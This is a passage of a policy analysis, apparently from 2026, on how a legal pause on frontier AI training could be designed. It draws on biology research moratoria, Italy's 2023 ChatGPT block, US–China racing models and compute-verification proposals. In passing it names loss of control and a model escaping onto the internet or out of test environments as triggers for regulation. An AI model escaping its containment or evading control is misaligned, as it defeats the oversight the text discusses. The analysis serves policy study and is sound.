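Dean Ball's October 2025 proposal in *Be It Enacted* (Hyperdimensional) avoids most of this problem. It would bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years, and the bar would then expire automatically. In exchange, large developers would have a permanent duty to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, which would give Congress something to learn from during those three years.

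OpenAI proposed its own bar on state regulation in June 2026. Congress would copy the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from regulating the same risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the state rules could be gone before the federal ones worked. Congress can override state laws in a day, but a federal office would have to develop a way to measure recursive self-improvement and loss of control, because no agreed method exists. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying the bar until the federal system was running.

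### Building change into the law

Legislators who want to restrict research can try to write a law that changes with the technology, for example by letting an agency set the thresholds. This is essential for compute limits because better algorithms make fixed limits less effective. But Khan notes that an American agency has to publish a draft, take comments and justify the change before it can rewrite binding rules. If that takes a year, AI may have progressed as much in that year as it used to in two. Khan adds that an agency free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from the company that knows most.

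The EU left the details of its rules for general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice, which officials can update without amending the AI Act. More than twenty companies have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so each has to show in some other way that it obeys the rest of the law. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* favors non-binding "soft law" of this kind for AI but concedes that it is far from perfect. Soft law works much better for testing and reporting than for a pause, which fails if one leading company declines to join.

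Expiry dates are another remedy. Dickinson and Frazier favor them because a legislature has to find evidence that a rule works before renewing it. An expiry date also shifts the advantage in a political deadlock from a restriction's supporters to its opponents, because the restriction lapses unless the legislature renews it.

A duty to review a law is weak, because legislators can ignore it. By 2008 Congress had missed the deadline for reauthorising every American environmental statute, and the old rules stayed in force. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that Congress will write adaptive laws at all, since voters reward visible action and revisions look like backtracking.

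A law could instead take effect when a measurement reaches a set threshold. Suppose a pause had to begin once AI progress reached twice its earlier speed. METR's benchmark estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The pause would begin if the law used the top of that interval, but not if it used the central estimate or the bottom. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", which a judge could read either way.

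Tests also become less useful as models improve. By August, models were scoring so high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the results no longer distinguished between them, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people 16 hours or more. METR could estimate only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks that take people at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If a law had set a threshold of 24 hours, nobody could have determined whether the model had crossed it.

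When companies run out of useful tests, they rely on weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence on automated research didn't adequately support the report's conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey. A legislature could address this uncertainty by presuming that a company has crossed the threshold unless the company proves otherwise. The pause would then be more likely to start too early than too late. More obvious events, such as a model's escape onto the internet, would be easier to prove, but some harm may have happened by then.

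Legislators can also grant officials a power now and let them decide when to use it, as the FRONTIER Act would. Officials could then respond to dangers that no test anticipated, without waiting years for a new law. But they have to be willing to act, and the commerce secretary serves a president who has called the fear of AI destroying the world a hoax. Officials could also abuse a power broad enough to cover any danger. Amodei's June proposal would let them block releases only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the others. That limit would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but officials couldn't act on a fifth danger until Congress added it.

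### If the regulator is never ready

Most of these remedies need a capable agency, and the EU has shown that a government can staff one. Uuk reports that the EU's AI Office employs more than 125 people and expects to reach the roughly 140 planned when it was set up in 2024. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office.

A rough calculation suggests that staffing isn't the main obstacle to reviewing new models. Anthropic finished three models in four months, a rate of nine a year. If five companies kept that pace and each review took 11 weeks, as METR's study did, about ten reviews would be running at any time. With ten reviewers on each, the agency would need around 100 reviewers.

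Finding the right people and giving them what they need would be harder. Khan writes that a proper evaluation requires access to the models, the latest testing methods and the kind of talent that developers employ, and that the US government currently has none of these. Congress could order companies to provide access, but the government would have to compete with them on pay to hire their researchers.

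Regulators' workload would also grow as AI development sped up. Drug regulators already take seven to eight years over a typical drug, and Amodei expects AI to overwhelm them by producing many more candidates. An AI regulator would face the same problem in its own field.

The law therefore has to provide for an agency that runs late, and the proposals do so in opposite ways.

| Design | If the agency is late | Who gains from the delay |
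|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint: a test before release, with a deadline | The company may release the model | Developers with new models |
| The Commission's first draft of the EU postponement: rules start once standards are available | No rules yet | Companies that would have to comply |
| The final EU postponement: rules start on fixed dates | Rules start anyway, unless lawmakers postpone them again | Nobody, unless they do |
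| Sanders–Casar bill: a pause until the department is ready | The pause continues | Supporters of a long halt, and companies whose models are already on sale |

Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes the Commission's draft, which was close to what Dickinson and Frazier call a sunrise clause, a provision that delays a law until the government can enforce it properly. Delay makes sense for paperwork, because badly prepared rules waste everyone's time, but less sense for an irreversible danger, which could cause harm before the standards are ready. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, if the department is slow, society instead loses new models and whatever good they would have done.

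Long delays are common enough that this choice matters. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Khan writes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A department that had to define superintelligence, license every frontier developer and judge their safety plans would have a much harder job. If it took as long, a pause that began in 2027 would still be in force in 2031.

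Congress could avoid an accidental ban by setting a date for the pause to end unless members voted to extend it. That would give the department a deadline, but the Europeans writing standards for high-risk AI also had one, and lawmakers postponed it six days before it was due.

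## What happened when other research was paused or restricted?

Biologists have worked under pauses with a set end date, pauses that lasted until officials wrote new rules, and bans with no end date. The closest example in AI is Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT, which restricted the use of a model rather than research.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium with genes from a cancer virus, or with new resistance to antibiotics, might escape and multiply, and that nobody could contain it. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the group.

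The letter had no legal force, but biologists generally complied. The halt lasted about seven months, until scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, and that a few experiments should still wait. One precaution was to use bacteria so weakened that they could barely survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they could contain an organism, but were binding only on scientists the NIH funded.

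That month the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing about a special laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. In July it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Less risky work could continue. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts that the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

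The council also asked a board of residents to study the question. Its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a physician and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, and none had done biology research. Cambridge Day reports that they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council adopted their recommendations and voted down the mayor's proposal for a complete ban. The Cambridge City Council ordinance of February 1977 made the guidelines binding in the city and required institutions to write a safety manual.

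Biologists later concluded that most of the experiments were much safer than they had feared, and NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s. The episode is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop and restart a line of research, but not that stopping prevented a disaster. Cambridge also acted before much money was at stake. Biogen, a Swiss-based company, did not announce plans to make recombinant DNA products there until 1980. The council then revived the residents' board to study manufacturing, and one councillor predicted "a giant industry", according to McKibben (1980).

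### Viruses made more dangerous

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Critics feared that an accident with the new virus, or misuse of the published method, could start a pandemic. In January 2012 the lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but they did not end the halt until a year later (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

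The government imposed a second pause. In 2014 federal laboratories admitted that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. Although none of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, on 17 October the Obama administration stopped federal funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Privately funded laboratories could continue. The pause had no set end date and lasted 38 months.

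Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the moratorium stopped 21 projects and that officials later let 10 of them go ahead. The written test for a waiver was strict, since the work had to be "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Either the moratorium covered a lot of work that wasn't very dangerous, or officials were generous with waivers.

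During the pause, the government held two symposia, hired a contractor to study risks and benefits, and had its biosecurity advisers carry out a long review. The most useful result was a better definition of the research to be covered. The pause had named three kinds of virus, whereas the new rule covered any work "reasonably anticipated" to create a pathogen that would probably spread widely and make people very ill. Some researchers objected that nobody can know what a pathogen will do before making it. Epstein answers that officials have to judge an experiment in advance, because it makes no sense to finish one to learn whether it should have begun. A regulator would have the same problem judging an AI model before it is trained.

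The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department began to review such projects one by one. It reviewed four in the next seven years, approving two with changes, funding only the safer parts of the third and rejecting the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some respondents may have misunderstood the definition or worked at the same institution. Unless that explains the difference, most of this research was escaping review.

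People also disagreed for years about what the pause had covered. NIH had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, and had decided that the pause did not apply to it. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, denied it. Epstein attributes this quarrel to the term itself, which Paul used for any work that makes a virus more harmful and Fauci used only for work that required the special review.

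The scientists never settled whether the experiments were worth doing. In 2017 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told the health news site STAT that the experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic. He also wanted the funding ban extended to private money. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the government's biosecurity advisers, replied that enhanced viruses would arise naturally anyway and that researchers had to stay ahead of them.

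In May 2025 President Trump ordered another temporary suspension of "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and NIH paused projects that might qualify, according to The Defender's *Trump Bans Most But Not All ‘Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research’*. Fourteen months later the administration announced a ban on federal funding with no end date. The ban covers any biological agent, not just those on a list, and institutions must check all their life-science research against it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Work that is only potentially dangerous can still be funded after an independent review. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban and notes that it mostly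 excludes purely computational work.

The American Society for Microbiology said the definitions were too broad and would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy does not cover private research, although a working group is to look at ways of covering it. People can fairly cite this case if they worry that a temporary AI pause would become permanent, or the previous case if they worry that it would end too soon.

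### Embryonic stem cells

The objection to embryonic stem cell research was moral. The cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but scientists destroy a human embryo a few days old to obtain a new line of them (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, 2012, *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*). In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed, but anyone with private money could still create new ones. The policy also partly relaxed the rules, because it allowed the first federal grants for work on these cells.

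The limit was burdensome because a scientist who wanted to use newer lines had to raise private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was doing less in the field as a result, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect from publications and citations using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group that it doesn't. In an invented example, output doubles in the comparison group while American output rises from 100 papers to 125. If American output had also doubled, it would have reached 200 papers, so it is 37.5 percent short despite having grown.

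Under the restrictions, American stem cell research produced 35 to 40 percent fewer papers than it otherwise would have, according to a summary by ITIF (2012), a technology policy think tank. The shortfall was largest in the first two years, and the later recovery came mainly from elite American universities and from Americans who worked with foreign partners. The estimate assumes that American research would otherwise have followed the same path as the comparison group, and it does not measure any effect on treatments. Part of the shortfall may also be due to scientists who left the field because they feared stricter rules.

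Other funders replaced some of the lost money. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an article in The Scientist, argued that the policy had increased total funding by provoking states, companies and charities to step in. California's voters approved $3 billion in 2004. Shinya Yamanaka's team in Japan found a way to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, first in mice in 2006 and then in people in 2007. This removed much of the need for embryos, though it would be a stretch to credit the American policy for the discovery. President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009, after seven and a half years.

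A limit on federal grants would have little effect on frontier AI companies, which don't depend on them. It would mostly slow down universities, which do some of the independent safety research.

### Heritable genome editing

When scientists edit the genes of an embryo that becomes a child, the child may pass the changes on. A mistake could harm a family for generations, and critics also fear that rich parents would buy advantages for their children. Seventy countries ban the practice as too dangerous, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). Most countries allow some laboratory research on embryos, usually only for the first 14 days after their creation. The main prohibition is on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and in most places it has no end date.

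In 2017 a committee of the American science academies concluded that doctors might one day be justified in editing embryos to prevent serious diseases, but not yet, according to KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017). A year later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls from embryos he said he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. China had guidelines against this but did not make it a specific crime until 2021, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison.

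The births led to louder calls for a moratorium. In March 2019, 18 scientists asked governments not to allow any such pregnancies for about five years. One of them was Eric Lander, a geneticist who had praised the 2017 report. In 2025, several gene therapy organisations asked for a moratorium of ten years. Governments have not agreed on a binding worldwide moratorium, so the restrictions still come from national laws, which vary.

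Research on embryos continued, and at first its results seemed to strengthen the case for the prohibition. The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA, and several studies found that this could cause large unintended changes in embryos, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter at a time. Hunt describes two 2026 studies that used it on human embryos with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark, a UCLA biologist who was not involved, said that six years earlier she had considered gene editing in embryos a non-starter, but now thought it might become possible as a treatment. Other scientists warned that large obstacles remain.

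Some of the rules on heritable genome editing are now under review. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that the country's health research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, withdrew it in 2025 after objections, and in October 2026 took part in a national dialogue that began a wider consultation. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that emerging ways to reverse an edit undermine the traditional case for prohibition. If they are right, the option-value argument for waiting is also weaker.

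The prohibition has mostly held, but one scientist violated it, and most of the world found out only after two children had been born. The damage stayed small because the children can't be copied. A developer who secretly trained a dangerous AI model and published its weights would do much more harm, because other people could copy them.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent, provisional order under EU privacy law that stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy (Garante Privacy, *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). The Garante was worried about privacy rather than catastrophe, and saw no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train a model. OpenAI then blocked Italian users. On 11 April, the authority agreed to suspend its order if the company met a list of conditions,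 most of them by the end of the month.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after four weeks, and OpenAI never had to stop training models. By then the company had made changes that included a form letting Europeans keep their chats out of its training data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The authority still wanted OpenAI to check users' ages. It fined the company 15 million euros in 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because the Irish regulator should have taken over the case, according to Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy*.

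*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used the sudden block as a natural experiment. It followed more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It reported that Italian output fell by about 50 percent for two working days and then recovered. That figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day about 2.4 percent of these users published a release, and the block cut that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their work showed no clear change.

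The same economists have replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days before and after the block. They found no significant effect on overall output, though Italians closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks. Less experienced users did better. For two days they were about 10 percent more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

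This may be because the ChatGPT of 2023 often gave wrong answers about code and beginners couldn't spot the errors, or because it distracted them. Other AI coding tools stayed available throughout, so the study can't show what programmers would lose without any AI. It is even weaker evidence of what they would lose in 2026, when models write most of the code at the leading laboratories.

Many Italians looked for ways around the block. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a scale of 100, than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated they would have been without the block, and over the week the difference averaged 21 points. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9 percent. Searches don't measure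 how many people got around the block, but the lower weekly average suggests that people found a way in within days and stopped looking.

This is good evidence that one country can't easily keep its citizens from using a model that runs elsewhere, but poor evidence about a ban on training, because a company can't use a VPN to conceal a data centre.

### How far the same conditions hold for AI

All five cases are well known, which makes them a biased sample. Scientists who quietly drop a dangerous idea don't publish about it, and a halt that everybody ignored may never have been recorded. Four of the five cases also come from biology. The five cases can suggest what helps a pause work, but not how often pauses work.

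The pauses in research on recombinant DNA and enhanced viruses came closest to achieving what their supporters wanted. In both cases, few laboratories did the work, it was publicly funded and easy to observe, and the commercial stakes were modest.

| Case | Laboratories | Could outsiders see the work? | Main source of money | Commercial stakes | Did the restriction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
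| Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | Few at first | Yes, in papers and grant applications | Government | Small | Yes |
| Enhanced viruses, 2014–17 | Few | Yes, in grant applications | Government | Small | Yes, with 10 exemptions |
| Embryonic stem cells, 2001–09 | Many | Yes, in papers | Government, then also states, companies and charities | Moderate | Only for federal money |
| Heritable editing | Few | Not always | Mixed | Small so far | Mostly, with one famous breach |
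| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | One company | Yes | Private | Large | The company complied, but some users got around it |
| Frontier AI | Few | Partly | Private | Enormous | |

Frontier AI meets the first condition best because few companies can afford the chips, whereas a biologist in 1976 could splice genes in a fairly ordinary laboratory. This may no longer hold once better algorithms let smaller groups do the same work.

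Officials had a list of virology projects to stop because virologists had to describe their experiments to the government before they could get funding. AI companies don't have to submit their research plans to anyone, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a data centre is training a new model. Audits could make the work more visible if legislators required them before a pause began.

Presidents restricted research in 2001, 2014 and 2025 without a new law because the government was paying for it. Epstein points out that officials who wanted to cover private virus research would need a new law or new regulations under an existing one. Frontier AI training receives almost no public funding, so a pause would also need a new law or regulations and would be harder to start than those presidential restrictions. Cambridge is the most useful exception to this reliance on funding, since the council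 wrote its rules into local law, but it governed a single city.

The biggest difference is commercial. The 1976 Cambridge moratorium delayed some university experiments, whereas a pause on frontier training would threaten the return on the vast sums that companies are now spending on data centres. Companies would therefore fight a pause much harder than Harvard did, and would have more to gain by cheating.

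It also matters who asks for the halt. Berg and his colleagues were doing the research themselves, as were the flu scientists of 2012. Most people who signed the 2023 open letter on AI were not building frontier models. The employees' letter of July 2026 came from people who were, but it asked for the means to slow down rather than a halt.

Another advantage of the recombinant DNA pause was that biologists could test their precautions by checking whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory. No experiment could settle the dispute about enhanced viruses, which was over whether the benefits justified the risk, and the government reopened it more than seven years after the first funding pause had ended. The safety of a superintelligence is at least as hard to test. But whether a company can keep its agents inside a test environment is much like the question the biologists answered,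 so a pause that depended on it could also end once tests showed that the precautions worked.

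## Would a pause in one country be overtaken by others?

A national law binds only the companies and researchers under its jurisdiction. If Congress stopped American companies from training stronger models, Chinese companies could carry on until they caught up, and then build the models Congress had feared. American companies could try to move their training runs to countries without such a law, and engineers who wanted to keep working on frontier models could move too. The United States would have given up the benefits of new models without avoiding the danger, and would have less say in how anyone handled it.

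*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, which said that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The strength of this argument depends on how far behind the rivals are and whether they would keep up their speed with nobody ahead of them.

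### How far behind the rivals are

The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so the gap between open-weight models and closed American ones roughly indicates how far China is behind. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. On its capabilities index, that was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, put the best open model 3.4 months behind in June 2026.

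The measured gap depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. A single release can also change the gap. DeepSeek V3 was almost ten months behind in December 2024, the widest gap in the June comparison, but the 17-benchmark study found the narrowest gap a month later, when the same company released R1.

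All these figures compare released models. American companies also have unreleased models, so their lead is probably longer, although Chinese companies may have some too. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. In September, President Trump gave a longer estimate than any of these, "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

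Even a small gap is more serious when companies publish their models' weights. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model as capable as the ones Congress had forbidden, people in the United States could run it too.

### With nobody ahead to copy

The AI Futures Project argues that an American halt would also slow China, because Chinese companies distil stronger American models and adopt methods that American researchers discovered. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up. Scher and colleagues expected the nearest Chinese company to need only about six months.

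These two estimates imply different degrees of reliance on copying. If China is six months behind but would need twelve months to close the gap on its own, it would be moving at half the frontier's present speed without copying. The United States could then probably slow to half speed without losing its lead. If China would need only six months, it can move at full speed on its own, and each month of an American halt shortens the lead by a month.

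The difference also affects how much safety research a pause would allow. In Gan's model, a rival that needed only six months to catch up would leave the regulator 24 months instead of 30. Research would have to be at least 72 percent as productive as the scenario assumed, instead of 57 percent.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers' progress depends partly on copying American models. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Z.AI, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation. Z.AI's competitor Moonshot has started distilling models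 from Google and Meta instead, according to the Russian article *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026).

But Chinese companies also develop their own methods. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits a new architecture. On 23 November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches models three or four times its size. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that safeguards against distillation mainly affect the later training behind intermediate releases. The large pretraining runs behind flagship models depend more on compute.

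American companies would presumably also keep selling their existing models during a pause, and Chinese companies could go on training their own models on the outputs. This copying would help them most while they were catching up, which supports the six-month estimate. Overtaking would be slower, because a company in the lead has no stronger model to copy.

Theft could reduce the benefit of racing. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government, so China might obtain a superhuman model soon after an American company built one. The group argues that the American lead could be larger by the time such models arrived if companies slowed their research while quickly improving their security. But a pause alone wouldn't make companies improve their security.

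Even so, the group thinks a purely American slowdown could gain at most about a year. If China were about to take the lead, the government could let American companies speed up again. To do that in time, it would need to know how good China's unreleased models were.

### Moonshot and the chips it rents

American export controls give some idea of what happens when a determined developer can't get enough compute. They have restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres abroad need a licence to supply Chinese companies with the computing power of roughly 750 or more Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent in other advanced American chips. Operators that already sell such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials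 will decide case by case, VOA reports.

Moonshot is especially vulnerable to a loss of overseas compute because it rents its compute and prefers foreign suppliers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the six months between releases could stretch to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, and that chips available in China couldn't replace it. Kimi K4 might then not appear until about the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been looking for compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors, according to The Business Times. It also reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

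If the interval doubles, Moonshot will move at about half its old speed. A company that started four months behind and moved at half the leader's speed would be ten months behind after a year. Nobody has observed this slowdown yet. The rule is only weeks old, and the estimate comes from an unnamed person and assumes that officials refuse every licence.

Other Chinese developers depend less on foreign data centres. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips, and that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. The Decoder reported that Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the total computing power of Huawei's chips will be only 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

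The earlier controls did not keep Chinese models more than a few months behind. Anthropic blames smuggling, rented compute and distillation. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within US control. Anthropic competes with these developers and benefits if they fall behind. Its explanation is plausible, but Chinese engineers may simply have learned to do more with fewer chips, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The new rule should help tell them apart, because if closing one of the routes Anthropic blames has little effect, its explanation will look weaker.

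The rule also matters for American companies that might move abroad to escape a pause. It shows that the US government can regulate a data centre in another country because of the chips inside it, and Congress could use the same method against an American developer that moved its training to, say, Malaysia. Researchers are harder to hold back because they could take their methods abroad, though they would still need a great many chips to train a frontier model there.

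### When stopping serves a country's own interest

People who expect rivals to keep going when one country pauses usually assume each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues tested this assumption with a game in which two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that wins safely gets 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If either country loses control of a superintelligence, both get −C. Racing carries a 15 percent chance of losing control, and pausing carries none.

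A pause in this model is temporary, so somebody still wins eventually. Let P be a country's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and s the chance that a racer stays in control, here 0.85. The gain in speed from racing is B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If the rival pauses, the country does better to pause too when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})(1-P) - 1$$

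If the rival races, the country should still pause when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-P) - 1$$

The table lists the smallest C that satisfies each condition. Unless noted otherwise, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.2. With these values, a C of 1 means that the gap between catastrophe and losing is the same size as the gap between losing and winning.

| Country's position | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
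|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Ahead, with a 73 percent chance of winning | 0 | 0.70 |
| Behind, with a 27 percent chance of winning | 1.57 | 3.63 |
| Level, but the winner's advantage is only 0.7 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| Level, with less uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.59 | 8.86 |

When two countries are level, both race if C is below 0.76 and both pause if it is above 2.16. In between, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races if it doesn't, so diplomacy can decide the outcome. When one country is ahead, there is also a range of C, from 0.70 to 1.57, in which the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, as opponents of a unilateral pause predict.

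The standard model of an AI race, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, gives gloomier results. In that model, competitors can choose any level of safety, and close rivals reduce safety to get ahead. The harm from losing control never exceeds the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit, and the harm from losing control, C, becomes the most important number in their model. Suppose that two countries are level and one pauses. If catastrophe is no worse than losing, racing is worth 0.58 on average to the other country and pausing 0.50. If C is 2, racing is worth only 0.37, so pausing is better.

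However, the model overstates the chances of a country that pauses alone. With these figures, a country that pauses while an equal rival races still has a 32 percent chance of winning, but opponents of a moratorium think it would have almost none. If its chance is zero, the second condition can never be met, however terrible the catastrophe. The rival's race already carries the full 15 percent risk, and a second racer adds nothing to it in this model, so a country that pauses only gives up its own chance of winning. Fear of catastrophe alone could still justify a pause that both countries observed, if they were level and C was above 2.33. In reality, a second racer would probably add to the danger, which is some reason to stop even if the other side doesn't.

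Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see a loss of control as more damaging. They cite opinion polls, the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023, and statements by scientists. This is weak evidence about C, because the game depends on how the leaders of the United States and China compare catastrophe with defeat. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Roussel and colleagues accept that the conditions for a moratorium look limited at present.

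In the model, a bigger lead makes it safer for the United States to pause but gives China more reason to race. The table shows that the C at which a country will join its rival's pause rises from 0.76 when the two are level to 1.57 when it is behind. Chip controls that widen the US lead make a unilateral pause easier, but they may therefore make a mutual one harder to reach.

### What inspectors would have to check

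Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide, perhaps for decades. A council led by the United States and China would run it. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and DeepSeek's R1 model had already used about four times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

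The countries would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence work, electricity use and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 would reach 10^22 operations in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. A thousand hidden chips could reach 10^24 in a month. The limit is low enough to stop a serious attempt to cheat, and is far below the 750-chip threshold of the American export rule.

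At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to check that companies were running old models and not training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of this checking. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest built-in limits on training, licences that the chips need to run, and identity checks on anyone who buys large amounts of compute. They concede that the hardware isn't ready.

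Barnett and colleagues graded measures like these by technological readiness. "High" means no technological obstacle remains, and "low" means that nobody has a working prototype or that important details are still undefined.

| What governments need to do | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Track shipments from manufacturers | High |
| | Build chips that report their own location | Low |
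| | Gather chips into registered data centres | Medium |
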